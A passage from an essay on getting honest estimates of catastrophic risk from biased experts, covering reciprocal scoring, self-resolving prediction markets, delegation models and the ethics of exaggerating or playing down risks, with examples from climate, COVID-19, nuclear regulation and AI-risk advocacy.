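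People who predicted others well gave lower estimates of risk, which might be a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. The top fifth of the AI experts also contained only five people.

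Participants had months to argue and money to gain by persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The researchers found that people who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which would have lowered their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI.

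Some participants offered simpler explanations in comments on the institute's announcement, complaining that replies could take more than a week and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better-organised discussion might have changed more minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the questions that have since been settled, so those results don't show which group to trust.

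### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that never needs to know whether the event happened. Experts arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few experts receive a flat fee, and the others are paid according to the final forecast r. An expert who moves the forecast from p₀ to p earns

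r log(p/p₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

If an expert moves the forecast from 2% to 5% and the final forecast is 5%, she earns 0.016. If the final forecast is back at 2%, she loses 0.012. The last expert's forecast can be used in place of the actual outcome because she has seen all the earlier forecasts and has evidence of her own. An earlier expert who exaggerates may mislead those who come after her, but she has less effect on the final forecast if enough of them bring independent evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium.

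They also point out that nobody earns anything if everyone repeats the same number, so experts have less to gain from lazy agreement than in peer prediction. This is true if they repeat the opening forecast, but a group could agree on a different number. If the market opens at 2% and everyone has agreed on 10%, the first expert earns 0.084, about five times what she would earn for honestly moving it to 5%. The others earn nothing, but they would lose money by giving any other number, and the first expert could share her winnings with them.

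The proof also assumes that each expert's evidence is independent of the others', given the truth, and that they would all interpret the same evidence in the same way. Experts on a catastrophe often rely on the same few studies, so the final forecast may contain little that an early expert didn't already know.

Srinivasan and colleagues say that their design needs testing. Experiments on simpler versions have had mixed results. In 2020 Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij found that a market that paid out at its own closing price was as accurate as an ordinary one at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants did not understand the instructions. A 2012 study of 78 people found that such markets were slightly worse than ordinary ones, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

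### Stakes and shared errors

Lehmann notes that schemes of this kind assume the experts don't care what the decision-maker does with their answers, but the regulator's adviser does care. If the regulator scores her against a panel that she expects to say 2%, saying 5% costs her as much as it would if he scored her on the outcome, so he would still need a Brier payment of about £1.1 million to keep her honest.

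Peer scoring can encourage misreporting if the panel shares her stake. Suppose every member thinks the disaster would be as bad as she does and wants the measure as much. Each may expect the others to say 5%, even if they have never discussed it. Saying 5% then gets her both the measure and the best score, while an honest expert who says 2% loses money. Scoring on outcomes would never reward the panel for agreeing on a false number.

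The regulator could score her against people with no stake, but they may know less than she does, and she would have to predict their ignorance. A more promising approach is *peer betting*, in which people bet on how many others will give a particular answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) modeled peer betting with an outside incentive to lie and concluded that larger rewards make people more truthful. In one of their experiments, peer betting led 10% more people to admit breaking safety rules on infectious diseases. But the embarrassment of admitting this is probably a much weaker incentive to lie than an adviser's wish to prevent a catastrophe.

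Scores based on other experts can't reveal an error that all the experts share. If every member of a panel reported two and a half times her credence, their agreement would look as good as if they had all been honest. The COVID-19 forecasters learned that their forecasts had been too low only because the government counted the deaths.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty without knowing the truth, and concluded that they can't yet be recommended for use in science, policy or business. Few experiments have tested them, and the evidence is mostly weak. Many of the schemes are too complicated for participants to understand, so the incentives can't work as intended. Lehmann also found that people often answer quite accurately without any reward, and that a badly designed reward can make them less honest.

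He thinks these schemes only have to beat simply asking people for their views, since the questions they are meant for can't be scored on outcomes. Reciprocal scoring did beat simply asking in the 2021 experiment. Karger and colleagues argued in 2022 that it would be worth using for existential risks even if it improved forecasts only modestly and only for the next one to five years, because so many lives are at stake. This argument is convincing only if the scoring doesn't distort the forecasts. The 2022 tournament reduced that danger by having participants state their own beliefs separately from the predictions that earned them money. They had no direct financial reason to misreport their beliefs, but none to report them accurately either.

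## Is it better to let a biased expert decide than to ask for advice?

A regulator who asks a biased expert for advice keeps control of the decision but doesn't learn everything she knows, because she has a reason to blur or distort it. If he lets her decide, which economists call *delegation*, she uses everything she knows but pursues her own aims. Delegation needs no payments, and nobody has to observe the outcome, so it avoids the obstacles to scoring forecasts of catastrophes.

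Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision-maker does better by delegating than by asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with his uncertainty.

### Four arrangements compared

The simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the best action θ lies anywhere from 0 to 1 and the expert wants an action higher by b, shows how large the difference can be. The decision-maker's expected losses are:

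- 1/12 if he hears nothing and chooses ½
- 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 if he takes advice and the expert can send at most N distinct messages
- b² if she decides freely, because she always chooses θ + b
- b² − (4/3)b³ if she decides but may not choose anything above 1 − b (for b up to ½)

| Bias b | No advice | Best advice | Expert decides freely | Expert decides under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
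| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The regulator considers every probability from 0 to 10% equally likely, and his adviser prefers a figure half a percentage point higher than he does (b = 0.05). His typical error is about 2.9 percentage points without advice, 1.3 points with her advice and 0.5 points if he lets her decide.

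In this model, the decision-maker does better to let the expert decide freely than to ask for advice whenever the advice would convey any information. The loss from delegation is b². The loss from advice is b² + 1/48 with two messages, and with more messages the b² term is multiplied by at least 8/3. The ratio between the two losses is largest for small biases, where the loss from advice is about b/3. At b = 0.01, that is 0.0033, compared with 0.0001 for delegation. The expert also prefers to decide, since she then gets exactly what she wants. Once the bias passes about 0.29, the decision-maker does better to ignore the expert than to let her decide.

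### Why a ceiling helps

With a ceiling of 1 − b, the expert still takes her favourite action when θ is below 1 − 2b. When θ is higher, she would like to exceed the ceiling but has to stop at it. The decision-maker then learns only that θ lies between 1 − 2b and 1. With that information, he would also choose 1 − b, the middle of the range. The ceiling cuts his average loss in that range from b² to b²/3 and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

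If he makes the decision himself, which is equivalent to setting a ceiling and a floor at the same point, he uses none of her knowledge. Giving her a free hand uses all of it but lets her overshoot everywhere. The ceiling stops her overshooting at the top, where she would otherwise take the most extreme actions. At b = 0.3 it cuts the loss under a free hand by 40%, which makes delegation worthwhile when a free hand would not be. At b = ½ the ceiling falls to ½ and she always chooses it, so he might as well decide without her.

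The decision-maker needs to know the expert's bias to set the ceiling correctly. Jain and Roy find that under such a rule he benefits most from learning that the conflict of interest is large, because he then knows when to take discretion away from the expert. When he relies on advice, he benefits most from learning that there is no conflict, because he can then believe everything he hears.

### Vetoes and intermediaries

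A more obvious safeguard is to let the expert propose an action and keep the right to reject it. Dessein found that a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose the regulator spends nothing if he rejects a proposal. An adviser whose credence is 0.3% would like him to spend as if it were 0.8%. If he worked out her credence from that proposal, he would reject it, because spending nothing is closer to what he wants. So she proposes 1.1%, as an adviser with a credence of 0.6% would. He then can't infer her credence from a proposal of 1.1%, so he faces the problems of cheap talk again.

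Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes this result. According to Garfagnini and colleagues, he argues that the threat of a veto can stop the expert from proposing certain low-quality projects, so a veto may be better even when her bias is small. They also cite a 2008 paper by Tymofiy Mylovanov, which shows that a veto can work as well as the best delegation rule if the decision-maker carefully chooses what happens after a rejection.

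The regulator could arrange that a rejection means spending as if the probability were 9.5%. If the adviser proposes 3%, he infers that her credence is 2.5%, which is closer to 3% than to 9.5%, so he accepts. If she proposes 10.2%, he infers 9.7%, which is closer to 9.5%, so he rejects the proposal. She ends up with the same choices as under the ceiling, and he never has to approve anything against his own judgement.

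Dessein also found that it is sometimes best to hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the expert's bias is 0.3 and the regulator appoints a deputy whose bias is 0.15. The expert tells the deputy more than she would tell the regulator, because the deputy's aims are closer to hers, and the deputy's bias does less damage than hers would. The expected loss is 0.066, which is lower than with no advice (0.083) or with letting the expert decide freely (0.090), but higher than with a ceiling (0.054). In this model, if the expert's bias is below about 0.17, no intermediary does better than letting her decide.

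### Yes-or-no decisions

Letting the expert decide gains the decision-maker nothing when the choice is yes or no and he would follow her advice, because her advice already determines the decision. If he would ignore her advice, delegation is worse for him. The regulator ignored his adviser's warnings when he thought the probability was somewhere between 0 and 8%. If he let her decide, she would order the £10 million measure whenever she thought the probability was above 1%. By his values, he would then lose £875,000 on average compared with never ordering it.

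He could do better if he had many such decisions to make. Suppose he is responsible for 80 similar dams whose chances of failure are spread evenly from 0 to 8%. About 30 of them exceed his 5% threshold for taking the measure, so he lets her choose any 30. She would like to protect about 70, but with only 30 allowed she chooses the most dangerous, which are the ones he would have chosen. Protecting each one is worth about £3 million to him on average. The quota works only if he knows roughly how many dams are dangerous, and it doesn't help with a disaster that can happen only once.

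### When advice is better

*Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) shows that a decision-maker who doesn't know the expert's bias may prefer asking for advice to letting her decide. Suppose her bias is 0.3, but the regulator thinks she is equally likely to exaggerate risks or play them down. She can then usefully report "high" or "low", and he chooses 0.66 or 0.34 in response. An alarmist says "low" only if θ is below 0.2, while an expert who plays risks down says it whenever θ is below 0.8. His expected loss is 0.058. If he knew she was an alarmist, he would learn nothing from her report, and his loss would be 0.083. Because he doesn't know which way to correct, he still learns something from either report.

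In this example, asking for advice is clearly better for the decision maker than letting the expert choose without limits, which would give him a loss of 0.090. But if he let her choose any value between 0.3 and 0.7, his loss would be 0.054. So uncertainty about her bias is a good reason not to delegate without limits, but a weaker reason not to delegate at all.

Asking for advice is also better than letting the expert decide in yes-or-no decisions when the decision-maker has evidence of his own. Garfagnini and colleagues consider a decision-maker who decides alone when his evidence is very strong in either direction and otherwise lets the expert decide. He does better if he asks for her recommendation and combines it with what he knows. Asking for her recommendation is also better than requiring both of them to agree, because an expert who knows that he must agree too can be less careful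 about voting yes.

The expert may also choose what to investigate. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019), an expert who will make the decision finds out which action suits her best and takes it. If she has to persuade someone else, he discounts advice based on that kind of information, so in some situations she looks for information that is equally useful to both of them. Advice is then better than delegation. This depends on her wanting to investigate at all. In other experiments, where investigating took effort, experts had less reason to make that effort when someone else kept control of the decision.

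### When the decision-maker has no probabilities

Ceilings and quotas depend on what the decision-maker expects before he hears from the expert. For an unprecedented catastrophe, he may have no basis for any expectation. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a decision-maker in this position, who knows the expert's bias and wants to minimize his worst-case loss.

If he must announce a fixed rule, he should let her decide freely when her bias b is ½ or less, and otherwise choose the middle action himself. A ceiling doesn't help, because his worst-case loss is still b², at some value of θ below the ceiling. Any action between b and 1 that is always available will be exactly what she wants for some θ, and it will then be b too high for him. If he allows only actions below b, they are all more than b too low for him when θ is 1.

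He can do better by randomizing which actions she may choose. With a bias of ½, he could fix the action at ¼ with probability one third and otherwise let her choose any action from ½ to 1. The fixed action limits his loss when θ is low, and letting her choose limits it when θ is high. His worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.1875.

The best rule has three parts. A low default action is always available, a range of actions just above it never is, and above that gap the expert may sometimes choose within an interval whose ends he draws at random. The default is

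b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and his worst expected loss is the square of this. At a bias of ½ it is about 0.167, a third less than under the best fixed rule. At 0.3 it is 0.081 instead of 0.090, and at 0.2 it is 0.039 instead of 0.040.

He and colleagues describe a way to run this in stages. The decision-maker announces the smallest action he might allow beyond the default. The expert either accepts the default or applies for more, and a lottery then decides whether to approve her application. The gap between the default and the smallest action deters applications when the need is slight. He and colleagues compare the scheme to firms that refuse small increases in investment but consider large ones. However, a regulator would find it hard to tell people living near a volcano that a lottery had turned down the scientists' request. The gain is tiny unless the bias is large, so a regulator who has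 no probabilities and whose expert shares most of his aims might as well let her decide.

In *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), an earlier paper that He and colleagues incorporated into theirs, McGovern, Napp and Zheng study biases that vary with the risk. If the two parties disagree little about small risks, the decision-maker should let the expert decide those. If she would want at least as much protection against the smallest risk as he would want against the largest, he should ignore her and fix an action halfway between those he would choose for the smallest and largest risks. McGovern and colleagues also find that quotas lose their advantage when he knows nothing about how likely the risks are or how they are related. Quotas, budgets and rankings work best in Alexander Frankel's 2014 model, where the decision-maker knows how the risks are distributed but is unsure what the expert wants.

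### Laboratory comparisons

People in experiments tend to delegate less than would be best in theory. In Lai and Lim (2012), *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, most participants delegated when delegating was predicted to pay better, but many kept control. They apparently expected the expert to reveal useful information, which experts did.

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) also let managers limit the choices they delegated. Their 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam played as managers or workers. A manager had to choose project A, B or C, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager earned 120 points from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker earned 10, 80 and 120. Managers could keep the decision and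 receive a message from the worker, or delegate the decision and rule out some projects.

| Chance that interests agree | Managers who delegated | Projects allowed, on average, by those who delegated | Managers who delegated when they couldn't set limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 37% | 2.7 | Not tested |
| 60% | 35% | 2.0 | 15% |
| 40% | 29% | 1.6 | 6% |

Managers set tighter limits when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. The share of managers who delegated did not fall significantly, although managers in the last two rows delegated significantly less when they could not set limits. In the fourth situation, workers without limits chose the project that hurt the manager 75–87% of the time. Workers whose options the manager had limited rarely retaliated by choosing badly.

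Managers who preferred advice lost little by it. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's, but only 2–12% of the time when they didn't. When the experimenters assigned the arrangement, managers earned significantly more from advice than from delegation if the chance of agreement was 60%, and about the same in the other two cases. The experiment is consistent with Dessein because his expert always wants more than the decision-maker does, whereas these workers disagreed with the manager only some of the time. An adviser who always wants more protection than the regulator is closer to Dessein's expert.

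### Nuclear safety regulators

Governments already delegate some decisions about rare disasters, usually within limits. The US Congress lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license reactors and require whatever it judges necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. The commission's own rules stop its staff from demanding further improvements at existing plants unless these would add substantially to safety and be worth their cost. This limits regulators who want more protection than the public would choose to pay for.

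A ceiling does not constrain a regulator who asks for too little. In autumn 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that its owner could look for cracks, but they agreed to let it run until mid-February. When workers inspected the reactor's lid, they found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money, although they may also have believed that a few more weeks were safe.

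The remedy for this bias is to require a minimum level of action. In 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of the lids of all reactors of this type, which limited its staff's discretion to wait.

### Who may accept a risk for other people?

A common objection to delegating such decisions is that experts know how likely a disaster is but have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should bear. The regulator's threshold is 5% and his adviser's is 1% because they value the harm differently, and evidence can't settle which of them is right. If he delegates the decision, her values replace his. Delegation is at least more open than misreporting, since everyone knows whose judgement they are relying on, but the people at risk may never have agreed to this.

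The usual reply is that an elected body can set limits in advance, such as ceilings, floors and quotas, and let experts choose within them. But the limits have to concern things that other people can observe, such as whether an inspection took place. If the law told the adviser to order the measure whenever the probability was at least 5%, she could do so by claiming 5%, and nobody could check. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, but whether a plant meets that goal depends on experts' estimates of very small probabilities.

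Spending limits should also depend on the harm. In the model, spending too much and spending too little are equally bad, but too little protection against a catastrophe may be far worse than too much, in which case the ceiling should be higher or removed. The people who set the ceiling will often know less about the most important risks than about others.

Delegation works only if the regulator does not interfere. When the adviser spends as if the probability were 3%, he can infer that she believes 2.5%, and he will be tempted to cut the budget. If he does, she will ask for more next time, and her decisions become ordinary advice. Yet public authority over the risk seems to require that someone can overrule her. The legislature could make passing a new law the only way to do so, which would stop routine interference and still let the public withdraw her powers. This would protect people from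 an expert who is too cautious or too careless over many years, but not from one who makes a single irreversible mistake.

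## Is it ever right to exaggerate or play down a catastrophic risk?

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists feel bound to tell the whole truth, with every caveat, but also want to prevent disastrous climate change. To win public support, he said, they have to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant being both.

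Schneider's critics usually leave out the last sentence of the quotation. He complained in 1996 that the economist Julian Simon had also attributed to him a sentence he never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth." He explained that he had been criticising media that give nobody time for caveats. His solution was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write longer articles and books that gave the details. Even so, the full quotation implies that a scientist might have to trade honesty for effect.

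Anthony Fauci, who advised the US government during the COVID-19 pandemic, said he had adjusted his public estimate of the herd immunity threshold as polls on vaccine acceptance changed. The threshold is the share of people who must be immune for a disease to die out. If each carrier would infect R others in a population with no immunity, the threshold is 1 − 1/R, which is 67% when R is 3 and 80% when R is 5. Early in 2020 Fauci cited 60–70%, like most experts. By December he cited 75–85%. In a *New York Times* interview, which the Deccan Herald reprinted as *How much herd immunity is enough*, he said he had given 70–75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would accept a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He believed the real range was 70–90%, but would not say 90% because it might discourage people.

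A few days later he denied deliberately moving the goalposts and called his figures "guestimates", according to KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%*. New evidence that the virus was spreading more easily than scientists had first thought justified some of the increase, and the later figures all lay within the range he considered plausible. But by his own account he chose among them partly by looking at polls, which is misreporting as defined here.

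### The case for exaggerating

The simplest argument for exaggerating a catastrophic risk is that it could save many lives. A measure that cuts the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one percentage point saves 10,000 lives on average. Most people think it right to lie to a murderer to save one life, so it seems strange for an adviser to refuse to report a 2% risk as 5% to save thousands.

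The adviser can say that the regulator, though not a murderer, is ignoring victims outside his jurisdiction who have no say in his decision. If he has no right to endanger them, his 5% threshold isn't simply his own business.

Exaggeration may also leave people with more accurate beliefs. If an audience treats 2% as zero, an honest report of 2% will lead it to underestimate the risk. In the online discussion of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, one participant pointed out that people constantly hear that they should take unlikely claims seriously because the consequences would be huge, and learn to ignore such claims. People who expect exaggeration will also discount an honest number, as in the models described earlier.

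The other side may be distorting the risk too. Suppose an adviser believes the risk is 2%, the company's engineer says it is 0.5%, and the regulator takes the midpoint of what they tell him. If the adviser reports 2%, the regulator will believe 1.25%. If she reports 3.5%, he will believe 2%. On this view, an adviser who refuses to exaggerate lets the less scrupulous side skew the regulator's estimate.

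### Exaggeration and climate agreements

Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements*, give an economic reason why exaggeration might help. Each country gains when others cut emissions, so it is tempted to leave the work to them, and too few countries join climate agreements. In their model, a news organisation knows more than countries do about how much damage climate change will cause. In equilibrium it suppresses some of what it knows, which makes countries too pessimistic when the damage is mild. More of them then join, and the world is better off.

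That result applies once the damage is known to be mild. Hong and Zhao find that exaggeration, when judged before anyone knows the truth, may do good or harm, because the countries allow for the bias. Suppose, for example, that the damage will be either mild or severe, an agreement would be worthwhile in both cases, and countries will sign only if they think the chance of severe damage is at least 50%. If the media always say "severe", the countries learn nothing and rely on their prior estimate. If that estimate was 60%, they sign in both cases, and the exaggeration has helped, because an honest report of mild damage would have led them not to sign. If it was 40%, they never sign, even when the damage is severe and an honest report would have persuaded them.

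The model also assumes that the countries are all alike and that there is a single news source. Lusk, in *Information manipulation a good idea?*, asks how anyone would know that an exaggeration had produced the right amount of action without diverting money from better uses, and what people will do once they find out. The magazine *Townhall* claimed in a headline that academics had proved it was okay to lie about climate change. In *Media bias and the climate issue* (2014), Hong and Zhao reject this reading and say they were explaining why the media exaggerate. They told Lusk much the same by email, according to *Information manipulation revisited*. But their paper did list "information manipulation" as a novel mechanism alongside taxes and quotas, so the misunderstanding wasn't entirely the critics' fault.

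An organisation that can't invent evidence may still gain by withholding it. *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) models a climate panel that wants the best outcome for the world and would lose its reputation if caught fabricating evidence. The panel publishes every estimate of the harm from greenhouse gases above some level and may stay silent about lower ones. Countries can't tell whether a silent panel has a low estimate or none. As the panel becomes better informed, countries have less reason to think a silent panel has no estimate, and eventually it has to publish everything.

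### Are scientists obliged to be open?

John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Moore (2018) sets out the reasoning in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*. People who accept scientists' claims assume that claims which meet scientific standards deserve belief, and that scientific institutions publish claims because they meet those standards. They judge whether institutions do this by a naive picture of how science works. In 2009, for example, someone published climate scientists' private emails, one of which mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline" in some data. Moore thinks the emails showed little out of the ordinary, but many readers took them for evidence of fraud. Openness can therefore destroy trust that scientists deserve.

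John concludes that scientists may "well-lead" the public by hiding uncertainties or claiming more precision than they have, if this brings people to the beliefs that the evidence best supports. Moore finds that economists also do this. According to Dani Rodrik, some keep their doubts about free trade out of public debate to avoid giving "ammunition to the barbarians".

The regulator's adviser could appeal to John's argument only if she expected the regulator to take "5%" to mean 2%. Well-leading is meant to give people accurate beliefs, but she wants the regulator to believe 5% when her credence is 2%. John also says that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking". If, as the phrase suggests, this means asserting something because it would be good for people to believe it, his rule forbids what she wants to do.

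Moore objects that well-leading works only if the audience doesn't know about it and already trusts the speaker. It is therefore useless with suspicious audiences, where scientists most need help. He also thinks the public can judge experts through intermediaries such as parliamentary inquiries, journalists and campaign groups. AIDS activists, for instance, learned enough to challenge how scientists ran clinical trials, and this may have improved the trials. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* also rejects John's position, and Figdor's *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) argues that it looks weak when applied to science journalism.

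### The case against exaggerating

The regulator has the right to decide whether to spend £10 million, and an adviser who says 5% when she believes 2% takes that decision from him without his knowledge. She can argue for her values honestly by telling him, "I think the chance is 2%, and I think you should act at 1%, because people abroad would die too." If he refuses, she can take the argument to his superiors or the press. Similarly, Schneider urged scientists to tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, but what to do about it is a choice of values.

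She also puts her later warnings at risk. By her own values, the lie gains £10 million. If her credence were later 8%, the measure would be worth £70 million to her, and the regulator would order it if he believed her. So if she expects to give such a warning, the lie's expected loss exceeds its gain once it adds more than one in seven to the chance that he will ignore her. Even if the disaster would leave nobody to warn, experts usually have to warn about it for decades beforehand, so they need people to keep believing them.

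Exaggerating a catastrophic risk harms honest experts, because audiences then discount their warnings as well. Exaggerations also compound. If a scientist, the agency that employs her and a newspaper each multiply the figure by 2.5, a risk of 2% reaches the public as 31%. If specialists in different kinds of disaster exaggerate to different degrees, a government can't tell which risk to deal with first.

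The expert may also be wrong. Suppose several experts study the same risk and each decides privately whether to exaggerate. The one with the highest estimate has the strongest reason to do it, and her estimate is the most likely to be too high. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Her colleagues could correct her if she reported her real estimate and her reasons, but by exaggerating she hides the estimate they would need to check.

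These objections don't rule out every case. If an official had been bribed to ignore a danger, he would have a much weaker claim to an honest answer, and the adviser might have no honest way to stop him. But she would also need to be confident that her estimate was right and that she wouldn't be found out. Estimates of catastrophic risks are seldom good enough for that, and opponents have every reason to look for exaggerations. So I expect justified cases to be very rare, and an expert who believes she is in one is probably mistaken.

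### Experiments on trust

Much of the argument about trust rests on assertion. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) claims that people lose trust when they suspect someone is withholding information for their own good. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness raises trust when the news is good but lowers it when the news is bad, so the best way to increase trust at present is to lie. It considers this a problem and recommends teaching people that science is fallible.

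Experiments suggest that advisers can admit uncertainty without losing much trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a number with a range around it noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more.

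A 2021 study by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes is closer to Fauci's problem. Participants read different descriptions of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Describing the drawbacks openly made them less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered their trust.

In a study of false alarms by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that sometimes recommended salt unnecessarily. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost improved both the decisions and participants' willingness to follow the advice.

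These results favour stating a probability and its uncertainty plainly. But participants in the three studies never learned that an expert had deliberately exaggerated, so the results don't show how much trust experts lose when an exaggeration is discovered. The decisions were also either hypothetical or trivial compared with those about a catastrophe.

### Playing a risk down

People who play a risk down often say they want to prevent panic. Moore cites a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this. Before the L'Aquila earthquake, officials also wanted to calm people. In both cases, the people who were not informed were the ones in danger, and they lost the chance to prepare or protect themselves.

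The two errors also differ in their possible size. Exaggeration can cost the regulator at most the £10 million he spends on the measure. Playing down an almost certain disaster costs him nearly £190 million, the £200 million loss less the cost of the measure. This makes understatement look worse whenever protection is cheap, but it does not hold when the precaution is itself dangerous, such as evacuating a hospital, or when alarm would stop people from protecting themselves, which is what Fauci feared.

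Another motive for playing down a risk is to seem reasonable. This has divided campaigners who worry that AI could kill everyone. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) claimed that many of them privately thought progress towards AI as capable as people should already have stopped, but publicly backed milder proposals. These were mainly "responsible scaling policies", under which companies promise safeguards, or a pause, when their systems reach certain levels of capability. Leahy and Alfour wrote that politicians and others then saw the two of them as a minority. They considered hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people to be lying, whatever the intention.

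Paul Christiano, a researcher whom Leahy and Alfour's post accused of silence, replied that he had never hidden his views and had often said that the risk would be lower if the world could build AI later and more slowly. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the people accused held the belief attributed to them, since many thought that other policies could bring the risk below 10% and that a badly designed pause might not help. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected to accusations of bad faith without strong evidence. One reader of the post argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15.

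Other replies conceded part of the criticism. One commenter on the same post, who had interviewed policy workers, wrote that many were more worried about AI seizing control than about AI-designed biological weapons. They believed in both dangers but stressed the weapons because officials took them more seriously. They feared that a clumsy newcomer who talked about AI seizing control could discredit everyone. The commenter did not consider this emphasis lying, but worried that officials might not hear the workers' greater concern until it was too late. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that concealment made honesty harder for others, but after moving to Washington had become more sympathetic to people working with government.

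Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that speaking cautiously about AI risk doesn't work. His example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because people who really expected extinction would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners could tell that something was "fishy". He admits that the episode fits both views.

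Soares's better evidence is the reception of a blunt book that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they asked for comments, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who work in AI, and most elected officials, declined to comment. The praise shows that some influential people will listen to an alarming message, but not that a bolder bill would have passed in California. One of Soares's critics in the online discussion thought a bolder bill would have been easier to attack.

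Soares wants people to say what they believe without embarrassment, not to exaggerate. He told the same critics that nobody should pretend to find something obvious when they don't. He would still like campaigners who put the risk at 25% and those who put it at 90% to set that disagreement aside and say that the whole enterprise is reckless. A participant with the lower estimate replied that they couldn't honestly call for a stop without saying what kind, because many ways of stopping could make things worse. The participant compared such a call to Iranian leftists' confident calls for the end of the Shah's regime.

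### Lying, selection and silence

Part of this dispute is about the word "lying". *On lies and liars* reports that a reader defended omissions by pointing out that the courtroom oath has to mention "the whole truth" separately. Whatever one calls it, an adviser can mislead with statements she believes. The table shows some of the ways the regulator's adviser, whose credence is 2%, could do this.

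| What she does | Does she believe what she says? | What he may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Lies: "5%" | No | The chance is 5% |
| Selects: "One estimate is 10%" | Yes, if there is one | Experts generally think it is about 10% |
| Rounds: "A few per cent" | Yes | It could well be 5% |
| Emphasises: describes the deaths in detail | Yes | The disaster is likely |
| Stays silent | – | She sees no danger |

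None of the last four is always wrong. Every summary leaves something out, and nobody objects to rounding 4.6% to 5% unless it changes the decision. Emphasis can correct a misunderstanding. If people ignore a 2% annual risk, an adviser can truthfully tell them that it comes to 45% over thirty years, provided the risk is constant and independent from year to year.

Whether a selective or distorted answer is acceptable depends largely on what the listener has asked for. A campaigner who mentions only biological weapons has not promised a complete list of her fears, but a regulator who asks an adviser for a probability will reasonably assume that the answer is her best estimate. Vague answers to direct questions are harder to judge. At a US Senate hearing, a senator asked Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, what risk highly capable AI posed and how soon it would matter.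 He replied, "I don't know", and described precautions that would make sense either way. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post thought this reply did not reflect his beliefs, while another thought it a stretch to call it a lie. Without knowing what he believed, nobody can tell whether he was being evasive or admitting ignorance.

### Value judgements in an honest report

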